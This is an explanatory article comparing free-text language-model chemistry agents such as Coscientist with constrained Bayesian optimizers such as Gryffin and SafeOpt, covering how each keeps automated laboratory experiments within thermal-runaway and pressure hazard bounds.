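# Language-model chemistry agents that choose experiments without formal safety limits

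## How an automated laboratory chooses a reaction, and what makes one dangerous

An automated chemistry laboratory, also called a "self-driving laboratory", is a set of instruments that automatically dispense, heat and analyse mixtures, connected to a program that decides what to mix next. Chemists usually use it to improve a known reaction by finding the catalyst, temperature and concentration that give the most product. A series of experiments in which each result informs the next choice is called a campaign, and the program or person that suggests the next experiment is called the proposer.

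Until a few years ago, the program that chose an automated laboratory's reactions was nearly always an optimizer, a mathematical procedure that picks from ranges a chemist has set. Since 2023, some laboratories have instead used a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Coscientist and ChemCrow, both from that year, are the best-known examples. If the chemist set the ranges well, an optimizer never proposes a mixture that would overheat, burst its container or give off poison. A language model that writes its choice as free text has no such ranges unless somebody adds them.

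### The closed loop

Both kinds of laboratory run the same cycle. The proposer designs an experiment by choosing, for example, a concentration, a temperature and a catalyst. A liquid-handling robot makes the mixture, and a heated block holds it at the chosen temperature. An instrument, commonly a chromatograph (which separates a mixture into its components), then measures how much product has formed. The proposer uses that measurement to choose the next experiment. Drug chemists call this the design-make-test-analyze cycle. The loop is closed when nobody has to carry the result from the instrument back to the proposer.

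Automated laboratories vary a good deal in how much of the experimental cycle they run without people. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) notes that a system that uses a language model does not necessarily prepare its own samples or run the whole cycle. In a typical set-up, an optimizer may select the experiments while fixed software drives the hardware and the instruments return the data. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) argues that the performance then belongs to the whole system, unless someone has tested the parts separately. Similarly, a campaign that ends without a fire does not show which component prevented one, or whether anything did.

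### An optimizer picks, an agent writes

A proposer's search space is the set of reagents, amounts and conditions it may choose from. Suppose a chemist allows five concentrations (0.1 to 0.5 moles per litre, in steps of 0.1), three temperatures (20, 30 and 40 °C) and six catalysts, which makes 90 possible experiments. The optimizer compares the yields so far and picks one of the 90 to run next. Bayesian optimization, the most common method, also accounts for how uncertain its predictions are. The optimizer may pick a poor experiment, but it cannot pick 60 °C or a different solvent, because the program doesn't include those options.

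*Data-science driven autonomous process optimization* (2021) describes a closed-loop system that tuned a Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a palladium-catalysed reaction that joins two carbon fragments. The team found that the most critical step was defining a set of "meaningful, broad, and unbiased process parameters", a decision people made before the machine began its search. A broad search space is good for yield, but it also includes more conditions that nobody has checked for safety. Defining the space explicitly gives people a place to set limits, but doesn't by itself make the system safe.

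A language model, by contrast, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Given an opening text, called the prompt, it continues one piece, or token, at a time. Tokens need not match chemical symbols. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Molecular LLM Agents* that a general-purpose model may split the symbols for chlorine and bromine into separate pieces. The model handles a molecule as a string of characters. Its training text contains many warnings about hazardous mixtures, and these influence what it writes, but when it writes about a reaction, it does not calculate the heat that the reaction gives off.

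A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request in an agreed format that names a program and its inputs. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the program and adds the output to the text the model continues from. The program, or tool, can be a literature search, a calculator or a robot's command queue. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results.

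In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on 1,078 chemistry tasks using the plainest version of the loop, known as ReAct (for reasoning and acting). At each step the model wrote out some reasoning and called one tool, and the software added the tool's output to the model's text, until the model submitted an answer or used up its budget of 10 to 100 calls. In the optimization tasks, a call to "run" an experiment returned a yield that chemists had already measured and published, and the model used the yields to decide what to try next. The best overall score was 0.545 out of 1, and the model that was best at choosing experiments ranked only twelfth overall. Most important for safety, agents often submitted chemically invalid results even though their tools had run successfully. A tool call that returns without an error shows that the software worked, but it shows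 little about the chemistry.

Suppose an agent is asked to raise a 30% yield, obtained at 0.3 moles per litre and 40 °C. It may well write that warmer, more concentrated mixtures react faster, which is true, and then tell the robot to run the reaction at 1.0 mole per litre and 60 °C. A chemistry student might reason the same way. If the robot's software accepts any value the hardware can deliver, the run starts.

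### What can go wrong in the flask

Most of the accident hazards come from heat. Many useful reactions release it, which is harmless as long as the heat leaves the mixture as fast as the reaction produces it. Otherwise the mixture warms, which speeds up the reaction and makes it release heat even faster. The rates of many reactions roughly double with every 10 °C rise, but the heat escaping through the vessel wall grows only in proportion to the temperature difference across it, so past some point the cooling cannot catch up. Chemists call this a thermal runaway. HEL Group's *Defining Criticality Classes*, a set of slides from a maker of laboratory reactors, describes the usual sequence, in which cooling fails, the temperature climbs, the reaction accelerates beyond what the cooling could handle, and the contents begin to decompose, releasing more heat. Reactions differ greatly in how much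 heat they release. IChemE's *Technical Process Safety Seminar*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, classes halogenations, diazotizations and organometallic reactions as highly exothermic (strongly heat-releasing), and hydrolysis and salt formation as only mildly so.

A runaway reaction can happen even when nobody is running a reaction on purpose. *Losing Your Heat Balance*, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, analyzes an accident with a tank of glacial acrylic acid, a liquid whose molecules can link up into a polymer. Once they began linking, they released heat far faster than the tank's surface could shed it. The entire contents polymerized, and the tank over-pressurized and exploded.

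Pressure can also build without a runaway if a reaction gives off gas. For example, suppose a sealed 20-millilitre vial is half full of a solution containing 0.5 moles of reagent per litre, and each mole of reagent releases one mole of gas. The reaction produces 5 millimoles of gas, which would occupy about 120 millilitres at room temperature and atmospheric pressure. Confined to the vial's 10 millilitres of free space, the gas raises the pressure by about 12 atmospheres. Heating a solvent above its boiling point in a closed vessel also builds pressure.

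Incompatible mixtures combine two substances that are each tolerable alone but react violently, or at least destructively, together. Because the danger comes from the combination, it grows quickly with the number of reagents; a hundred reagents make 4,950 pairs. One substance may also contaminate the other by accident. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), names Bhopal as the notable case of accidental contamination in storage. In 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate there, and the escaping gas killed thousands of people.

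A reaction can also go exactly to plan and leave an unstable product. Some materials decompose slowly in storage, heating themselves until they explode. HSE describes this happening to powders in dryers, and to residues left in a dryer after it is switched off. An automated laboratory that measures yield and moves on to the next vial would not normally check the product left in the last one.

When an accident harms people beyond the room, a toxic release is often the cause. In April 1998 an explosion at the Morton chemical plant in Paterson, New Jersey, injured nine workers and sent toxic chemicals into the surrounding neighbourhood, according to EHS Today's *Chemical Reaction Hazards*. Laboratories use smaller quantities, but people are closer to the reaction, and a mixture that gives off a poisonous gas can harm them without exploding.

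Scale changes all of these hazards, and heat most of all. A 100-litre batch has a million times the volume of a 100-microlitre one but only about ten thousand times the surface, so each litre has a hundredth of the surface through which to lose heat. Industria Química, a Spanish trade magazine, likens a production reactor that has lost its cooling to a perfectly insulated Dewar flask. Automated screening uses droplets and small vials, which stay cool during almost any reaction, so a thousand uneventful runs at that scale provide very little evidence that the first run in a flask will be safe.

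Runaways still happen to people who know these hazards. J. C. Etchells of HSE reviewed the incidents that kept reaching the regulator and attributed them to poor understanding of the reaction's chemistry and heat, inadequately rated control and back-up systems, and inadequate procedures and training (Etchells, in *Why Reactions Run Away*). An agent that chooses experiments freely can change the chemistry, which comes first on that list, from one run to the next.

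### How hot could it get?

The advice to firms in HSE's *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014) is that they must assess the risks of their chemical processes. For heat, the assessment starts from a quantity that takes one line to calculate. Suppose all the reaction heat stays in the mixture. The temperature then goes up by

adiabatic temperature rise = heat of reaction × concentration ÷ heat capacity per litre

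where "adiabatic" means that no heat gets in or out. The heat of reaction is in kilojoules per mole, the concentration in moles per litre (written M), and the heat capacity per litre is the energy that warms one litre of the mixture by one degree. The worst-case temperature is the temperature the mixture reaches if cooling fails and all the reaction heat stays in it, in other words the starting temperature plus this rise. Process engineers know it as the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction, or MTSR.

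An invented reaction makes this concrete. It releases 150 kJ per mole. Its mixture holds 1.8 kJ per litre per kelvin, and its solvent boils at 82 °C. (The solvent figures are close to those of acetonitrile, a common laboratory solvent. Masaryk University's *Safety lecture* (2020) also has a value of 1.8 for organic solvents, but per kilogram, and a litre of most organic solvents weighs less than that.) Dividing 150 by 1.8 gives 83, so each mole per litre adds about 83 degrees. For a starting temperature T in °C and a concentration c in moles per litre:

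worst-case temperature = T + 83c, which must stay at or below 82 °C

| Starting temperature | Concentration | Rise | Worst-case temperature | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 0.50 M | 42 °C | 67 °C | yes |
| 40 °C | 0.50 M | 42 °C | 82 °C | yes, just |
| 60 °C | 0.25 M | 21 °C | 81 °C | yes |
| 60 °C | 0.50 M | 42 °C | 102 °C | no |
| 60 °C | 1.0 M | 83 °C | 143 °C | no |

At 40 °C, the limit allows a concentration of about 0.50 M. The agent's proposal of 1.0 M at 60 °C is plausible, but if the cooling failed, the mixture would reach about 143 °C, 61 °C above the solvent's boiling point.

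The inequality is a hazard bound, a stated limit that can be checked before a run and that keeps the experiment away from a known danger. Checking it takes no judgement or knowledge of chemistry, only T, c and three measured or looked-up numbers. All 90 experiments in the small search space satisfy it, because the worst case, 0.5 M at 40 °C, gives a value just under 82. Adding 60 °C to the list of temperatures would introduce dangerous points, and an optimizer that maximizes only yield may well choose them.

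The limit depends on temperature and concentration together, so separate caps cannot replace it. A temperature of 60 °C is fine at 0.25 M, and 0.50 M is fine at 25 °C, but 0.50 M at 60 °C is not. The figure of 83 degrees per mole per litre applies only to this reaction in this solvent. In water, which absorbs about 4.2 kJ per litre per kelvin, the same reaction would add only 36 degrees per mole per litre. With different reagents, the 150 kJ per mole would also be wrong, and the inequality would still give a result, but it would not apply to the mixture in the vial.

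The check makes two simplifying assumptions. The first, that all the heat is released at once and none escapes, is much too pessimistic for a small vial and about right for a large reactor without cooling, so it errs on the safe side. The second, that nothing decomposes, errs on the unsafe side. Industria Química notes that the temperature rise from the intended reaction is usually moderate, and in many cases causes no more than a scare, but that the temperature reached can set off side reactions. If the invented mixture began to decompose at 70 °C, a run at 0.50 M and 40 °C would pass the check and could still run away. This is why engineers who classify processes by how dangerous they are, as in the five classes that HEL Group's slides illustrate, compare the worst-case temperature with the decomposition temperature as well as the boiling point. Decomposition temperatures come from measurements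 on the actual mixture, and no such measurements exist for a mixture that an agent has just devised.

### Agents on real reactions in 2026

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (June 2026) describes how the company's language model GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, a chemistry system that the company Molecule.one has connected to its own robotic laboratory. The two generated and ranked thousands of research proposals, and human chemists read the top few and chose four for testing. One was to add a mild oxidant called TEMPO to a Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms carbon–nitrogen bonds. Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds to test it, and the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%.

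The largest correction that people made to the machine's experimental plans was to remove dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO), a very common solvent, because the chemists feared that it could react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. A chemist reading the plan kept this incompatible mixture off the plates. OpenAI also says that people selected the proposals, reviewed the experimental plans and kept control of the physical equipment. Misuse, where somebody sets out to make a harmful substance, is a separate problem. A model that refuses harmful requests would not have caught the DMSO, because the request was not harmful.

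Human review did worse in the autumn, when Google and Molecule.one paired Maria with the language model Gemini 4 Argon and asked for a new single-pot reaction. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Maria set the conditions for 384 experiments and chemists adjusted the plan before the robots ran it. The intended reaction failed. Two ingredients in nearly all the mixtures were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed beforehand. ITHome's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a fuller Chinese account of the same report, adds that Maria planned the whole set in 30 minutes.

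Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone was in danger. The mistake wasted a round of experiments, and after the team replaced the incompatible ingredient, the next round succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts. But on a list of 384 mixtures, a clash that only spoils the product looks much like one that bursts the vial, and the specialists who checked this list missed the clash even though they had every reason to want the list right.

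## An optimizer that cannot leave its search space: constrained Bayesian optimization

The specialists who missed the clash in the list of 384 mixtures were checking choices a machine had already made. With an optimizer, a chemist can set limits earlier, in the calculation used to choose the experiments.

### How Bayesian optimization picks the next experiment

Running a reaction is slow and uses up material, so Bayesian optimization does most of its searching on a statistical model of the reaction, called the surrogate. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts the yield for any set of conditions, tested or not, and gives a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty of that prediction. It assumes that similar conditions give similar yields. A formula called the kernel converts the distance between two sets of conditions into a similarity, which is 1 for identical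 conditions and falls towards 0 as they grow apart.

With a single result, the calculation is short. Suppose the surrogate starts out expecting a yield of 30% everywhere, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the first run gives 50%. For conditions whose similarity to that run is k, and ignoring measurement error, the surrogate then predicts

expected yield = 30 + 20k, with standard deviation 20 × √(1 − k²)

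The expected yield is 48%, give or take 9 points, for conditions much like the first run (k = 0.9) and 32%, give or take 20 points, for conditions very unlike it (k = 0.1).

The optimizer chooses which conditions the robot runs with an acquisition function, a formula that scores each candidate from its expected yield and standard deviation. A common choice, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected yield. If the multiple is 2, the similar conditions score about 65 and the unfamiliar ones about 72, so the optimizer picks the unfamiliar ones. If it is 1, the scores are about 57 and 52, and the optimizer stays close to what worked. The robot runs the candidate with the highest score, the program adds the measured yield to its data and refits the surrogate, and the cycle repeats.

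Scoring candidate experiments uses no reagents, so the optimizer can score thousands before the robot runs one. A limit applied at this step rules out a dangerous mixture before the robot makes it.

### Limits that a chemist can write down

A known constraint is a limit that a chemist can write down and a program can evaluate before any experiment. Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, added such limits to Gryffin, an optimizer that their group had built for chemistry. Until then Gryffin, like most Bayesian optimization software, had treated every combination of the permitted values as available. In the paper's example, a chemist sets one temperature range, 10–100 °C, for both water, which boils at 100 °C, and tetrahydrofuran, which boils at 66 °C. The optimizer may then propose tetrahydrofuran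 at 90 °C.

The invented reaction, whose worst-case temperature is T + 83c and whose solvent boils at 82 °C, has the same problem with temperature and concentration. If the chemist allows temperatures from 20 to 60 °C and concentrations from 0.1 to 0.5 M, the search space includes harmless mixtures, such as 0.25 M at 60 °C and 0.5 M at 25 °C, but also 0.5 M at 60 °C, whose worst case is about 102 °C.

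Tighter separate limits would remove the unsafe corner, but also many safe conditions. The loosest safe pair of limits, about 47 °C and 0.42 M, keeps only 54% of the original range and excludes both of the harmless mixtures just mentioned. The joint limit T + 83c ≤ 82 keeps 86% and excludes only unsafe conditions.

In Gryffin, the chemist supplies a limit as a short function in the Python programming language. The function receives the proposed conditions and returns true if they are allowed and false if they are not. For the invented reaction it could be:

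```
def is_feasible(params):
    return params["T"] + 83 * params["c"] <= 82
```

The function can contain any test a computer can evaluate, including one that depends on the solvent. For the same reaction in water, the limit becomes T + 36c ≤ 100, and 0.5 M at 60 °C passes. When the search space is a short list, the chemist can apply the test to every entry in advance. Adding 60 °C as a temperature option to the 90 experiments described earlier brings the total to 120, and the joint limit excludes 18 of them.

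Hickman and colleagues define a hard constraint as a limit that the optimizer may not propose anything outside. A hazard bound has to be a hard constraint, because a soft constraint only lowers the score of undesirable conditions, and a high enough predicted yield can still outweigh that penalty.

### How the search stays inside the limit

Gryffin first draws random candidates from the whole search space, discarding any that the chemist's function rejects, until it has enough. It then moves each remaining candidate in small steps towards a better score. If a step lands outside the limit, Gryffin stops searching from that candidate and keeps its last allowed position.

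Hickman and colleagues also built a version that uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters candidates over several generations. If an altered candidate falls outside the limit but its parent was inside, the program searches for the edge by repeatedly halving the distance between them. For example, a parent at 40 °C and 0.30 M might have a worst case of 65 °C, and the altered candidate at 60 °C and 0.50 M a worst case of 102 °C. The midpoint, 50 °C and 0.40 M, has a worst case of 83 °C and fails. The midpoint between that point and the parent, 45 °C and 0.35 M, has a worst case of 74 °C and passes. The halving continues until the gap between the passing and failing points is within 1% of the range, and the program returns the passing point, here about 49 °C and 0.39 M.

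Every experiment Gryffin proposes is guaranteed to have passed the chemist's function. This guarantee holds from the first experiment, is not probabilistic, and doesn't depend on how well the surrogate predicts yields. It assumes that the function is right, that numbers such as the 83 are correct for the mixture in the vial, that the robot dispenses what the optimizer specified, and that the robot receives experiments only from the optimizer.

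The halving procedure also deliberately produces candidates close to the edge of the allowed region, because the best results are often there. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues observe in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* that when physical limits decide which designs are possible, the best design typically lies on the boundary. For a hazard bound, this means that the optimizer will use up whatever room the limit leaves. If the reaction actually released 165 kJ per mole instead of 150, the candidate at 49 °C and 0.39 M would have a worst case of about 85 °C, above the boiling point, and the function would still have allowed it. Any safety margin has to be built into the limit, for example by setting it to 72 °C instead of 82 °C.

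### What the tests of known constraints showed

Hickman and colleagues first tried the method on eight artificial problems with two variables each, where they already knew the best answer and had blocked off parts of the search space. They compared two versions of Gryffin with Dragonfly, another Bayesian optimizer, and with a plain genetic algorithm and random search, and repeated each test 100 times. In four of the problems, each variable could take 21 values, and the constraints left 311 to 362 of the 441 combinations. On average, random search needed 157 to 171 tries to find the best allowed combination, while Gryffin needed 12 to 36 and Dragonfly 11 to 39.

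All the methods stayed within the constraints, including random search, which has no model of which experiments are good or dangerous. This matters more for safety than the difference in speed, because it shows that the limit did not depend on how well a method chose experiments. A separate function rejected every proposal outside the limit.

The first chemistry test simulated a reaction that attaches small groups to C60, the football-shaped carbon molecule, for use in solar cells. A neural network trained on 500 earlier measurements stood in for the reactor, a heated tube into which two pumps feed the ingredients. The optimizer chose the temperature (100 to 150 °C) and the two flow rates (up to 200 microlitres per minute each). The total flow had to stay between 10 and 310 microlitres per minute, and neither flow could exceed twice the other. Together, these limits allow about 40% of the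 flow-rate pairs that the separate ranges would permit. Gryffin stayed within all the limits and found low-cost, high-yielding conditions faster than the other methods.

In the other test, Gryffin searched 1,408 candidate molecules for a type of battery. The constraint limited it to the 959 that scored above 0.9 in a program that estimates whether chemists could make a given molecule. Gryffin avoided the rest, but the scores were predictions, so this does not show that chemists could make the molecules it chose. A hazard bound based on a predicted heat of reaction instead of a measured one would have the same limitation.

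Neither test used a limit on heat or pressure, so the tests give only indirect evidence that this kind of filter enforces a hazard bound. That evidence is still fairly strong, because the program treats T + 83c ≤ 82 the same way as a limit on two flow rates. The method's known weaknesses might make the optimizer miss a good experiment, but they would not make it propose a forbidden one. Gryffin's random sampling becomes slow when less than about 1% of the search space is allowed, and it may overlook a small allowed region that is cut off from a larger one.

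### Limits that only experiments can reveal

Writing T + 83c ≤ 70 into the function requires knowing that the mixture begins to decompose at 70 °C. An unknown constraint is a limit that has to be found by experiment, and when the limit marks a hazard, the experiments that would locate it most clearly are the dangerous ones.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this situation, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It starts with a few experiments already known to be safe and works outwards in steps short enough that, given its assumptions, the next experiment is very unlikely to be unsafe. In the original version, the quantity being optimized, such as patient comfort during a medical treatment, is also the safety measure and must never fall below a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), a paper on tuning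 robots, extends the method to several safety measures alongside the quantity being optimized.

For a reaction in a sealed vial, the safety measure might be the pressure the vial can withstand minus the highest pressure it reaches, a margin that must not fall below zero. Suppose the chemist knows that this margin shrinks by at most 0.2 bar for each extra degree. If a run at 40 °C leaves a margin of at least 3 bar, after allowing for measurement error, then temperatures up to 55 °C are safe, because using up 3 bar would take at least 15 more degrees. If a run at 55 °C then leaves at least 1 bar, the safe range extends to 60 °C.

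In general, SafeOpt adds conditions x′ to the safe set when some conditions x already in the set satisfy

lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ threshold

where L is the fastest rate at which the safety measure can change (its Lipschitz constant) and the lower bound comes from the surrogate. Within the safe set, the algorithm considers conditions that might be the best ones, and conditions that might allow it to enlarge the set. It runs whichever of these is the most uncertain.

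The guarantee has two parts. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, no experiment in the whole campaign breaks the safety limit, and the algorithm converges on the best conditions that it can reach by safe steps. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out in detail what the guarantee depends on:

- At least one starting experiment is available, and all the starting experiments really are safe.
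- The safety measure never changes faster than L, and the user knows L.
- The safety measure is one of the functions that the chosen kernel can describe, and the user knows an upper limit B on its norm, a number that grows as the function becomes more irregular.
- Large measurement errors are no more common than a bell curve of known width R would allow.

The surrogate's lower bound is its expected value minus β standard deviations. In the version that most analyses now use,

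β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where γ measures how much the experiments so far could have revealed about the unknown function. A smaller δ, noisier instruments or a more irregular function all make β larger, which makes the algorithm more cautious.

The best conditions SafeOpt can reach can be much worse than the best overall. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that SafeOpt's reachable region is built by repeatedly adding the conditions that must be safe given those already in the set. The algorithm therefore never reaches a better region that lies beyond a stretch of unsafe conditions, a limitation that *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) also points out. This limitation seems acceptable for hazardous chemistry.

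With δ set to 0.01, the guarantee allows one campaign in a hundred to include an unsafe experiment, which a laboratory running a hundred campaigns a year might not find acceptable. Lowering δ is easy because it enters the formula only through a logarithm, but the calculated probability is valid only if the assumptions hold.

As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the formula for β with a fixed number, such as 2, 3 or 4, because the proper value was hard to calculate or made the algorithm explore too little. The safety guarantee does not hold with a fixed number chosen this way. To see whether this mattered, they generated a random function and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times, starting from safe points and with a slightly conservative value of L. The algorithm broke the safety limit at least once in 2,862 runs. Users who relied on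 the theorem in the original paper would have had no warning, since the program looks the same whether β comes from the formula or is a fixed number.

Fiedler and colleagues offer two repairs. The first computes β properly, using newer and tighter formulas, and so keeps the original guarantee. The second, an algorithm they call LoSBO, relies on L for safety and does not require B, which is hard to work out in practice from knowledge of the system. Users must still supply L, and Fiedler and colleagues warn against estimating it from trial experiments, because those experiments would themselves need to be safe.

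L is harder to set in chemistry than in most other applications. Suppose that in the sealed vial, a side reaction starts at 52 °C and produces gas so quickly that the gap shrinks by 2 bar per degree instead of 0.2. The run at 40 °C gives no hint of this, so the algorithm still approves 55 °C. If the gap shrinks by the full 0.2 bar per degree up to 52 °C, it closes at about 52.3 °C. Setting L to 2 bar per degree would have covered the side reaction and limited the next step to 1.5 degrees. Runaway reactions are dangerous because they start abruptly, so a rate measured at lower temperatures is a poor guide to L, and a chemist who knew the right value would already know a good deal about the hazard.

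### Learning the limit by crossing it

Chemists who use optimizers usually face a milder problem, in which some experiments fail, for example because a compound falls apart or a synthesis gives nothing to measure. The optimizer has to learn which conditions fail, and it can do so by trying them because these failures are tolerable. *Optimization with a priori unknown constraints* describes the simple default in Atlas, an open-source optimization library, which gives a bad score to any point that failed.

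*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) compares that approach with more elaborate ones that use a classifier alongside the surrogate for yield. The classifier estimates the probability that an experiment will work. One strategy multiplies the acquisition score by this probability. Another gives the probability more weight as failures accumulate. A third considers only experiments whose estimated chance of success exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.8.

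The filter version resembles a known constraint, except that the program sets the boundary itself and updates it after every result. The filter reduced failures but did not eliminate them. On four artificial problems with continuous variables, 7% to 16% of experiments failed with a threshold of 0.8, compared with 28% to 56% for random search. In a simulated search through 1,276 candidate solar-cell materials, of which only 111 were stable, 90% of the materials tried by random search were unstable, compared with 75% for the filter with a threshold of 0.5. Higher thresholds can also slow the search. In a simulated search for a cancer drug, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the failure rate from 29% to 20%, but the optimizer had to test about twice as many molecules to find the best one.

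Hickman and colleagues assume that violations are "inconvenient rather than catastrophic", and they treat safe optimization, where no violation is acceptable, as a different problem. Their advice on choosing a strategy is less careful about this distinction. They count the accidental preparation of dangerous substances among the most inconvenient violations and recommend a threshold near 0.8 for them. At that setting, between 7 and 16 in every hundred experiments failed in the artificial problems. Because the classifier needs failures to learn from, it is suitable for finding out which reactions give no product but not which ones explode.

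It is better to measure an unknown hazard before the optimizer runs. A chemist can heat a few milligrams of the mixture in a calorimeter, which measures heat release, to find the temperature at which decomposition begins. If it begins at 70 °C, the chemist can put a lower limit, with a margin, into the function. The dangerous measurement is then made only once, on a tiny sample in equipment built for it, and the optimizer never has to look for the boundary.

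### Hazards nobody wrote down

A function that checks only the worst-case temperature can pass a mixture that gives off a poisonous gas if nobody thought of the gas. Every method here that relies on a written limit has this weakness. The chemists who overlooked the incompatible ingredients in Google and Molecule.one's 384 mixtures would almost certainly have left that pair out of a constraint function written at the same time.

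An optimizer is limited by its written constraints and by its list of ingredients, and the list is the more powerful limit. A hazard that nobody wrote down can occur only if the search space contains the substances that cause it. Suppose a reaction uses two reactants, one solvent and six alternative catalysts. These nine substances make 36 pairs, but 15 are pairs of catalysts that never share a vial, which leaves 21 for a chemist to look up. That takes an afternoon, and the chemist won't have to repeat it, because the optimizer cannot add a tenth substance during the campaign. With a hundred reagents there would be 4,950 pairs, and the chemist would need a database and would probably miss something.

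The reply covers only pairs, and some hazards need three ingredients or an impurity. It also depends on somebody doing the afternoon's work, which the optimizer does not check. But because the list is short and fixed, a second chemist can read the ingredients and the function, notice that no line deals with gas, and add one before the robot starts. The objection therefore supports small search spaces and careful review. It would be an argument against written limits only if leaving them out made the unlisted hazards less likely.

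## Coscientist: experiments planned in free text

Coscientist, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University built in 2023, uses a language model to propose each experiment and write it as a computer program, which a robot then runs. Unlike Gryffin, Coscientist does not check proposed experiments with a chemist-written function before they go to the robot.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Four weeks later, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described an agent built around it that had planned and carried out two palladium-catalysed reactions. The peer-reviewed version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), came out in December. It named the system Coscientist and added a comparison with an optimizer. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current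 model would avoid some of its mistakes. The system's design is less dated, and it determines what checks a proposed experiment has to pass before it reaches the robot.

Gabe Gomes, who leads the group, told Scientific American in *The chemist who taught AI to run the lab* that the project grew out of his worry that chemists would not use a $50 million laboratory his university was building. Researchers would have to control the laboratory by writing code, and Coscientist was meant to let them ask for an experiment in plain English.

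### A planner with four commands

The central part, the Planner, is a GPT-4 chat session. Its standing instructions tell it to reason about its actions, search the internet, calculate all the quantities and then perform the reaction. The user types a request such as "perform multiple Suzuki reactions", and the Planner answers with one of four commands:

- GOOGLE sends a question to a second language model, which turns it into search queries, reads some of the pages and writes an answer.
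- PYTHON runs a short program written by the Planner, for example to work out how many microlitres of each solution a reaction needs.
- DOCUMENTATION looks up the instrument manuals.
- EXPERIMENT sends code to the instruments, or prints a procedure for a person to follow.

Software adds the result of each command to the conversation as if the user had typed it. Boiko, who designed the architecture, says in the National Science Foundation's *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner* that the team split scientific work into small pieces and then combined them.

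The team added the manual search so that the agent could use a heating and shaking module released after GPT-4's training text ended. They converted each of the 14 sections of the robot's manual into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software converts the Planner's question in the same way and returns the sections with the closest embeddings.

Boiko and colleagues call the four commands the Planner's action space. This space limits the kinds of step the Planner can take but, unlike a search space, does not limit what an experiment can contain. The program that follows the EXPERIMENT command can specify any volumes, temperature and order of mixing that the instruments accept.

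Coscientist runs code from the PYTHON command in an isolated container, which protects the user's computer from unexpected actions. The article describes no equivalent safeguard for the EXPERIMENT command, whose code mixes and heats chemicals.

### From prompt to plate

The main chemical test used an Opentrons OT-2, a small liquid-handling robot with one pipette for volumes up to 20 microlitres and another for up to 300. The team asked for a Suzuki coupling, which joins a boronic acid to an aryl halide (a ring-shaped molecule carrying iodine, bromine or chlorine), and a Sonogashira coupling, which joins an aryl halide to an alkyne (a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond).

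People had already filled the source plate with stock solutions. It held eleven substances: phenylboronic acid, the alkyne phenylacetylene, four aryl halides, two palladium catalysts, two bases and the solvent dimethylformamide (DMF). A second plate, for the mixtures, sat on the heating and shaking module.

The Planner first searched the internet for the proportions and conditions that chemists use for each reaction. It then chose the ingredients from the plate, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. The program failed because it called a heater-shaker method that did not exist. The Planner checked the manual, corrected the method name and resubmitted the program, which ran. The team analysed the mixtures and found the intended product in both.

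People moved the plates by hand and Boiko oversaw the chemistry experiments, but the team reports that no human made any of the decisions. The article does not describe anyone approving the conditions before the robot started.

The repair is impressive, but the Planner could make it only because the software returns an error message for a wrong method name, which it does not do for a concentration that is too high.

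Boiko and colleagues write that the system made no chemistry mistakes; for example, it never picked phenylboronic acid for the Sonogashira reaction. This is stronger evidence of chemical competence than of safety, because the wrong ingredient would only have spoiled a well. The eleven substances make 55 pairs, few enough for a chemist to look up in a day, and the people who filled the plate had chosen them for two routine reactions.

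### Different choices on different runs

Boiko and colleagues gave Coscientist the same task many times, and its choices varied. According to their chart, it picked iodobenzene 66% of the time and bromobenzene 30% in the Suzuki runs, compared with 84% and 12% in the Sonogashira runs. Its choice of catalyst and base also varied.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities, so its output can vary. A setting called temperature, unrelated to heat, controls how often it draws an unlikely token. In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues attribute the inconsistent suggestions of catalysts and bases to a high value of this setting.

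The Planner's stated reasons also changed between runs with the same request and the same plate. In one run it picked an especially reactive iodide for its reactivity, and in another it picked bromobenzene because it was reactive but less toxic than the iodides. For the final article, Boiko and colleagues sorted the Planner's justifications into eight kinds, such as reactivity, availability and common use, but none of the eight is toxicity, heat or any other hazard to people.

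Coscientist's choices vary between runs and no formal constraint checks them, so a safe choice on one run doesn't guarantee a safe choice on the next. Gryffin's proposals also vary, but each one has to pass the chemist's constraint function.

### The cloud laboratory and its catalogue

The team also connected Coscientist to Emerald Cloud Lab, which runs experiments for remote customers. Customers write instructions in the company's own programming language, which GPT-4 had not learned. The documentation search covered 114 experiment functions. In the tests, the agent found the right functions for each request, and a second GPT-4 session summarized how to use them.

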